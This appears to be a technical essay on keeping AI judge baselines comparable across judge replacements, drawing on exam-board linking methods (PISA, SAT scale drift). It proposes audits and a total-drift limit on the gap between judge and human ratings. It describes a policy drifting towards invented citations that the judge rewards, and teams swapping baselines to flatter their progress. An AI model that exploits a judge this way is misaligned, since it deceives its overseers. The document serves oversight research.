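A team can replace a baseline if it first uses the old and new versions on the same outputs and records the difference. It should then check the new version against stored outputs from the first checkpoint. Exam boards use a similar method, called linking, to make scores comparable across years, and their records show how small linking errors add up over time.

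### Why baselines wear out

A baseline depends on a set of prompts, a judge and a human standard, none of which lasts forever. If the policy passes 98% of the prompts, they leave little room to measure further progress. Prompts can also leak into training data. Exam boards face the same risk. Wiberg (2025) notes in *Equating Test Scores with Different Linkage Plans Using IRT Observed-Score Equating* that candidates may learn shared questions in advance if boards reuse them too often.

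An old judge may incorrectly score kinds of output that did not exist when its developers built it, and a hosting company may withdraw it. A team may also have good reasons to change its standard, for example by deciding that an invented citation should fail an otherwise good answer.

Replacing a baseline can also be abused. Feng and colleagues note that manufacturers have sometimes modified products because competitors struggle to compare themselves with a benchmark that keeps changing. A training team under pressure to show progress could benefit from a new baseline in the same way, so it should record the reason for the change and the measured difference before switching.

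### How exam boards link a new test to an old one

In the simplest design, the same people take both versions of a test. Moses (2025), in *Scaling, Equating, and Linking*, gives the standard linear formula for converting a score x on the new version to the old scale:

old mean + (old standard deviation / new standard deviation) × (x − new mean)

Suppose a group averages 60 on the old version, with a standard deviation of 10, and 57 on the new one, with a standard deviation of 12. A score of 69 on the new version converts to 70 on the old one, and 45 converts to 50. Adding the 3-point difference in averages would instead give 72 and 48, which overrates strong candidates and underrates weak ones.

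The US National Academies point out that candidates who take both versions may be tired by the second test or may have learned something from the first. Exam boards can instead give the two versions to different groups and include some of the same questions in both.

Suppose last year's candidates averaged 60 on the old version and 12 on the shared questions, while this year's averaged 62 on the new version and 13 on the shared questions. If one point on the shared questions corresponds to three on the whole test, this year's group would have averaged 63 on the old version. They averaged 62 on the new version, so it is one point harder, and the board adds a point to each score.

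The link is fully valid only if both versions measure the same thing under the same conditions and the conversion doesn't depend on which group of candidates the board used to calculate it. Moses describes these requirements as goals that real tests rarely meet perfectly.

In 2022, PISA, the international test of 15-year-olds, took 74 of its 234 mathematics questions from earlier rounds. According to the OECD's *The construction of reporting scales and of indices*, analysts first fixed the difficulty of the reused questions at their 2018 values while they estimated the difficulty of the new ones. They then checked each reused question and stopped fixing its difficulty if the 2018 value no longer fitted the answers.

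PISA also publishes a *link error*, which estimates how much uncertainty the linking adds to comparisons over time. The OECD's *PISA 2022 Technical Report* (2023) bases it on two separate analyses of the same students' answers. If Δ is the difference between a country's two averages and G is the number of countries, the basic formula is

link error² = (sum of Δ² over all countries) / G

The published values use a version that is less sensitive to outlying countries. The analysts first align the two scales to make the differences average zero, so the link error does not include any shift that affects every country equally.

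### How far the SAT scale drifted

The SAT, a US college admissions test, scores each section from 200 to 800. In *Multiple Linking in Equating and Random Scale Drift*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2011) studied 44 administrations of the test. When they linked each new form to only one earlier form, the converted scores moved further from the official ones as the chain grew. They explain this as a random walk, in which each link adds a small random error to those before it.

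Average scores alone can't show whether a scale has drifted, because either better candidates or a more generous scale could raise them. In *Consistency of SAT I Reasoning Test Score Conversions*, Haberman, Guo and colleagues (2008) found that average scores rose slightly between 1995 and 2003, more in mathematics than in the verbal section. The conversions from correct answers to reported scores were very stable over that period, except at the extremes.

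Researchers can separate these explanations by giving an old test form again. *A Scale Drift Study* (Liu, Curley and Low, 2009) did this in 2005 with forms from 1994 and 2001. The verbal scale had drifted upwards and the mathematics scale downwards by a similar amount. The rise in mathematics scores was therefore probably not due to a more generous scale. Averaging the two sections would have hidden both drifts.

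In a later study of this kind, *The Stability of the Score Scales for the SAT Reasoning Test*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2012) gave a 2005 form again alongside a 2010 form. The reading and mathematics scales had drifted upwards by at most 5 points on average, which accumulated random error could explain. The writing scale had drifted upwards by 11 points, probably for another reason.

Shorter chains reduce the random part of the linking error. Wiberg compared four ways of linking the fourth test in a series to the first, using 39 simulated scenarios with 500 repetitions each. A direct link always had the smallest overall error, and the chain through both intermediate tests had the largest. On real data from the Swedish admissions test, where the score distributions were similar, the choice of link made little difference.

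Linking to several old forms and averaging the results may also help. Liu, Guo and Dorans (2014), in *A Comparison of Raw-to-Scale Conversion Consistency Between Single- and Multiple-Linking*, found that this gave more consistent scores and recommended it whenever possible. Their conclusion is compatible with Wiberg's, although she presents hers as different, because she varied the length of a single chain and they varied the number of old forms. Liu, Guo and Dorans acknowledge that using more old forms exposes more old questions.

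### Errors over nine replacements

Suppose a team replaces its judge nine times and makes an error of about 0.01 each time it measures the difference between the old judge and the new one. Like random steps in the reward gap, independent errors mostly cancel, so their typical total is

√9 × 0.01 = 0.03

If every error is 0.01 in the same direction, the total is 9 × 0.01 = 0.09.

More data reduce the random part of the error, and they are easy to collect because the judges do all the scoring. If the old and new judges disagree on 10% of outputs, 1,000 outputs give a standard error of √0.1/√1,000 = 0.01 in their average difference. With 9,000 outputs per replacement, the typical total random error after nine replacements would also be 0.01.

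A team can introduce a constant bias by recording the difference between an old judge and its replacement as zero whenever it isn't statistically significant. With 1,000 outputs, a new judge that is 0.01 more lenient than its predecessor is only one standard error away, so a significance test will usually miss the difference. If each new judge is slightly more lenient than the last, these small differences add up unnoticed, just as they do between checkpoints. The team should therefore record the measured difference and its standard error even when the difference isn't significant.

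A difference measured on one kind of material may not hold for another. In Li's anchor experiment, switching Gemini models shifted scores by similar amounts for chatbot answers and summaries, but the experiment covered only one replacement.

### Replacing the judge in the worked example

In the worked example, the old judge passes 70% of outputs at checkpoint 20 and people pass 60%. Suppose the team switches to a better judge, which fails 40% of the outputs that the old judge passes but people fail. The two judges agree on everything else.

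| Scored by | Checkpoint 0 | Checkpoint 20 | Growth in the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 50% | 60% | |
| Old judge | 50% (gap 0) | 70% (gap 0.10) | 0.10 |
| New judge | 45% (gap −0.05) | 63% (gap 0.03) | 0.08 |

If the team switches judges but keeps its old starting gap of zero, the measured growth drops from 0.10 to 0.03 even though the policy has not changed, and most of the drift disappears from the record.

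To preserve the starting point, the team can have the old and new judges score the same outputs from checkpoint 20. The new judge's pass rate is 0.07 lower, so adding 0.07 to its later readings continues the old series. However, each further replacement needs another correction, which adds its own error.

The team can also have the new judge score the stored outputs from checkpoint 0, which gives a starting gap of −0.05 and a growth of 0.08. This is equivalent to Wiberg's direct link, and the chain stays one link long however many judges the team has used. If people scored 10,000 outputs at the start, the team can reuse those scores, so the new starting gap again has a standard error of about 0.005 and takes no human time to measure.

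The two results differ because the judges make different mistakes. The judges differ by 0.05 on the first checkpoint's outputs and by 0.07 on the later ones, so a correction measured on one checkpoint does not fit the other exactly. Keeping both series is worthwhile because the team could tell from a large or growing disagreement between them that the new judge treats recent outputs differently.

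The difference between the old and new judges can also vary by topic. Suppose the new judge is stricter by 0.05, 0.06, 0.07, 0.08 and 0.09 on five topics. Correcting all scores by the average, 0.07, leaves errors of up to 0.02, and the basic PISA formula gives a link error of 0.014. Any single topic's trend has this extra uncertainty, however many outputs people score, unless the team records a separate difference for each topic.

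Training teams have two advantages over exam boards. A judge model can rescore the same outputs without fatigue affecting the scores, so the old and new judges can both score all of the outputs instead of a third of them. A team that kept the first checkpoint as well as its outputs can also run it on new prompts when the old ones have leaked or become too easy, whereas an exam board can't give this year's test to its 1994 candidates. People and the current judge then score the first and latest checkpoints' answers to the same new prompts.

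Experiments with language models support only part of this procedure. Li and Zhang and Yang measured differences between judges on fixed items. The proposal to re-score the first checkpoint after each replacement is based on the experience of exam boards.

### When people change their standard

A change in the human standard needs different treatment, because the old and new scores no longer measure the same thing. The OECD faces this problem when it revises what PISA tests. It warns that changes in mathematics results between 2018 and 2022 partly reflect the test's new emphasis as well as changes in students' skills. When it changed its scoring methods in 2015, it kept the earlier results as they were and added the extra uncertainty to comparisons over time.

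A training team can go further by rescoring old outputs under the new standard. Suppose the stricter rule on invented citations lowers the human pass rate from 50% to 44% at checkpoint 0 and from 60% to 50% at checkpoint 20. The gap between the old judge and the human pass rate has then grown by 0.10 under the old standard and by 0.14 under the new one, from 0.06 to 0.20. The policy had been drifting towards invented citations all along, but the old standard did not count most of that drift as harm.

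At one minute per output, people would need about 17 hours to re-score 1,000 stored outputs. If the old and new scores disagree on 11% of outputs, roughly the disagreement rate among the *EUDAIMONIA* annotators, the average difference has a standard error of about 0.01. The team should mix old and new outputs without labelling which is which, so people can't favour the newer ones. It can then report both series and apply its alarms to the one that reflects what people want now.

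### A limit on total drift

Small steps can add up without triggering a per-step alarm, so a team can also limit the total. For example, it might allow the gap to grow by no more than 0.05 from the start, including growth in later runs that continue from the same policy. The per-step threshold of 0.106 is still useful for catching sudden exploits, since a true jump of 0.15 between two checkpoints would trigger the alarm about nine times out of ten.

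The total limit works best if the team has to show that the gap is still below it. With an ordinary alarm, the team assumes the gap is acceptable until the alarm goes off. When the true gap is 0.05, a single check of 400 outputs exceeds the usual threshold of 0.075 only 16% of the time.

An audit shows with 95% confidence that growth is below 0.05 only if the measured growth is at least 1.645 standard errors below that limit. With 400 outputs, the measured growth would have to be 0.008 or less, and a policy that had not drifted would fail this test more than a third of the time. Auditing 2,500 outputs takes about 42 hours and reduces the standard error, including the error in the starting gap, to 0.011, so the measured growth has to be 0.032 or less.

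| True growth in the gap | Reached in the worked example at | Chance of passing a large audit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Checkpoint 0 | Over 99% |
| 0.025 | Checkpoint 5 | 72% |
| 0.05 | Checkpoint 10 | 5% |

The team can also spread the allowance over the run. Over 40 checkpoints, an even share is 0.0125 for every ten, but the worked example uses the whole 0.05 in the first ten. Single readings are too noisy to enforce such small shares, so the team could fit a straight line from the starting gap through all its routine readings. At checkpoint 10, the forecast gap for the end of the run would average 0.20, with a standard error of about 0.06, which is far enough above the limit to justify an early large audit. At checkpoint 5, the standard error would be about 0.15, too large for the forecast to be useful.

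Errors from replacing judges count against the same limit. Over nine links, independent errors of 0.01 each would typically use up 0.03 of the 0.05, while errors in the same direction would total 0.09 and exceed it. A limit this tight makes the direct link to the first checkpoint almost necessary.

This kind of limit is only a proposal for language models. The closest evidence comes from Feng and colleagues' simulations of medical software, where comparing each update with all approved versions largely prevented a steady decline. However, their rules limited how often a bad update passed, not how far the software could drift in total.

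### How often to hold a large audit

The interval between large audits can depend on how much of the limit may already be gone. If a large audit measures no growth, the true growth could still be about 0.018, the upper end of the 95% range, which leaves 0.032 before the limit. If the team expects slow drift of at most 0.005 per checkpoint, the next large audit should come within six checkpoints. If the audit instead measures growth of 0.02, only about 0.012 remains, and the next one should come within two checkpoints.

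A six-checkpoint schedule would add about 250 hours of scoring to a 40-checkpoint run that already needs 267 hours for routine audits. A team without time for this could rely on routine sequential tests for drifts of 0.005 or faster and keep large audits for slower ones. The slowest drift that such tests would typically catch within 40 checkpoints adds about 0.025 to the gap over the run. Two such runs in a row would use up the limit without an alarm, so the team needs to do a large audit at least at the end of each run and always compare it with the original starting point.

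Large audits are also needed when something else changes, such as the judge, the scoring instructions or the kind of prompts. A regular schedule can miss when drift occurs. Stewart (1966), in *The Stability of the SAT-Verbal Score Scale*, found that a candidate who scored about 500 in 1963 might have been equal in ability to one who scored 465 to 480 in 1948. The scale had been highly stable from 1953 to 1963, so Stewart inferred that the shift happened between 1948 and 1953. Without the 1953 measurement, the same shift could have looked like slow drift over 15 years.

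### When the limit blocks improvement

A fixed limit can stop changes that people want. In the worked example, the gap reaches the 0.05 limit at checkpoint 10, when people pass 55% of the outputs. A team that automatically stopped training there would miss an improvement to 70% by checkpoint 40.

The limit applies only to the gap between the judge's ratings and people's, so a policy can improve without using any of it as long as the two agree. If they disagree enough to reach the limit, the team has a good reason to repair the judge. The team can collect outputs that the judge passes and people fail, use them to train or instruct a better judge, and continue from the same checkpoint.

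If that isn't possible, the team could raise the limit from 0.05 to 0.10 after a review, but it should keep measuring from the original starting point. Allowing another 0.05 from the current checkpoint would permit the same amount of drift at first, but after four such decisions the total gap could be 0.25 while every report still showed drift within a limit of 0.05.

Raising the limit makes sense only if people still prefer the newer outputs. Large audits at checkpoints 10 and 20 would show the human pass rate rising from 55% to 60%, a difference of about 3.6 standard errors. If the human pass rate had stopped rising while the gap kept growing, the team would have no reason to raise the limit.
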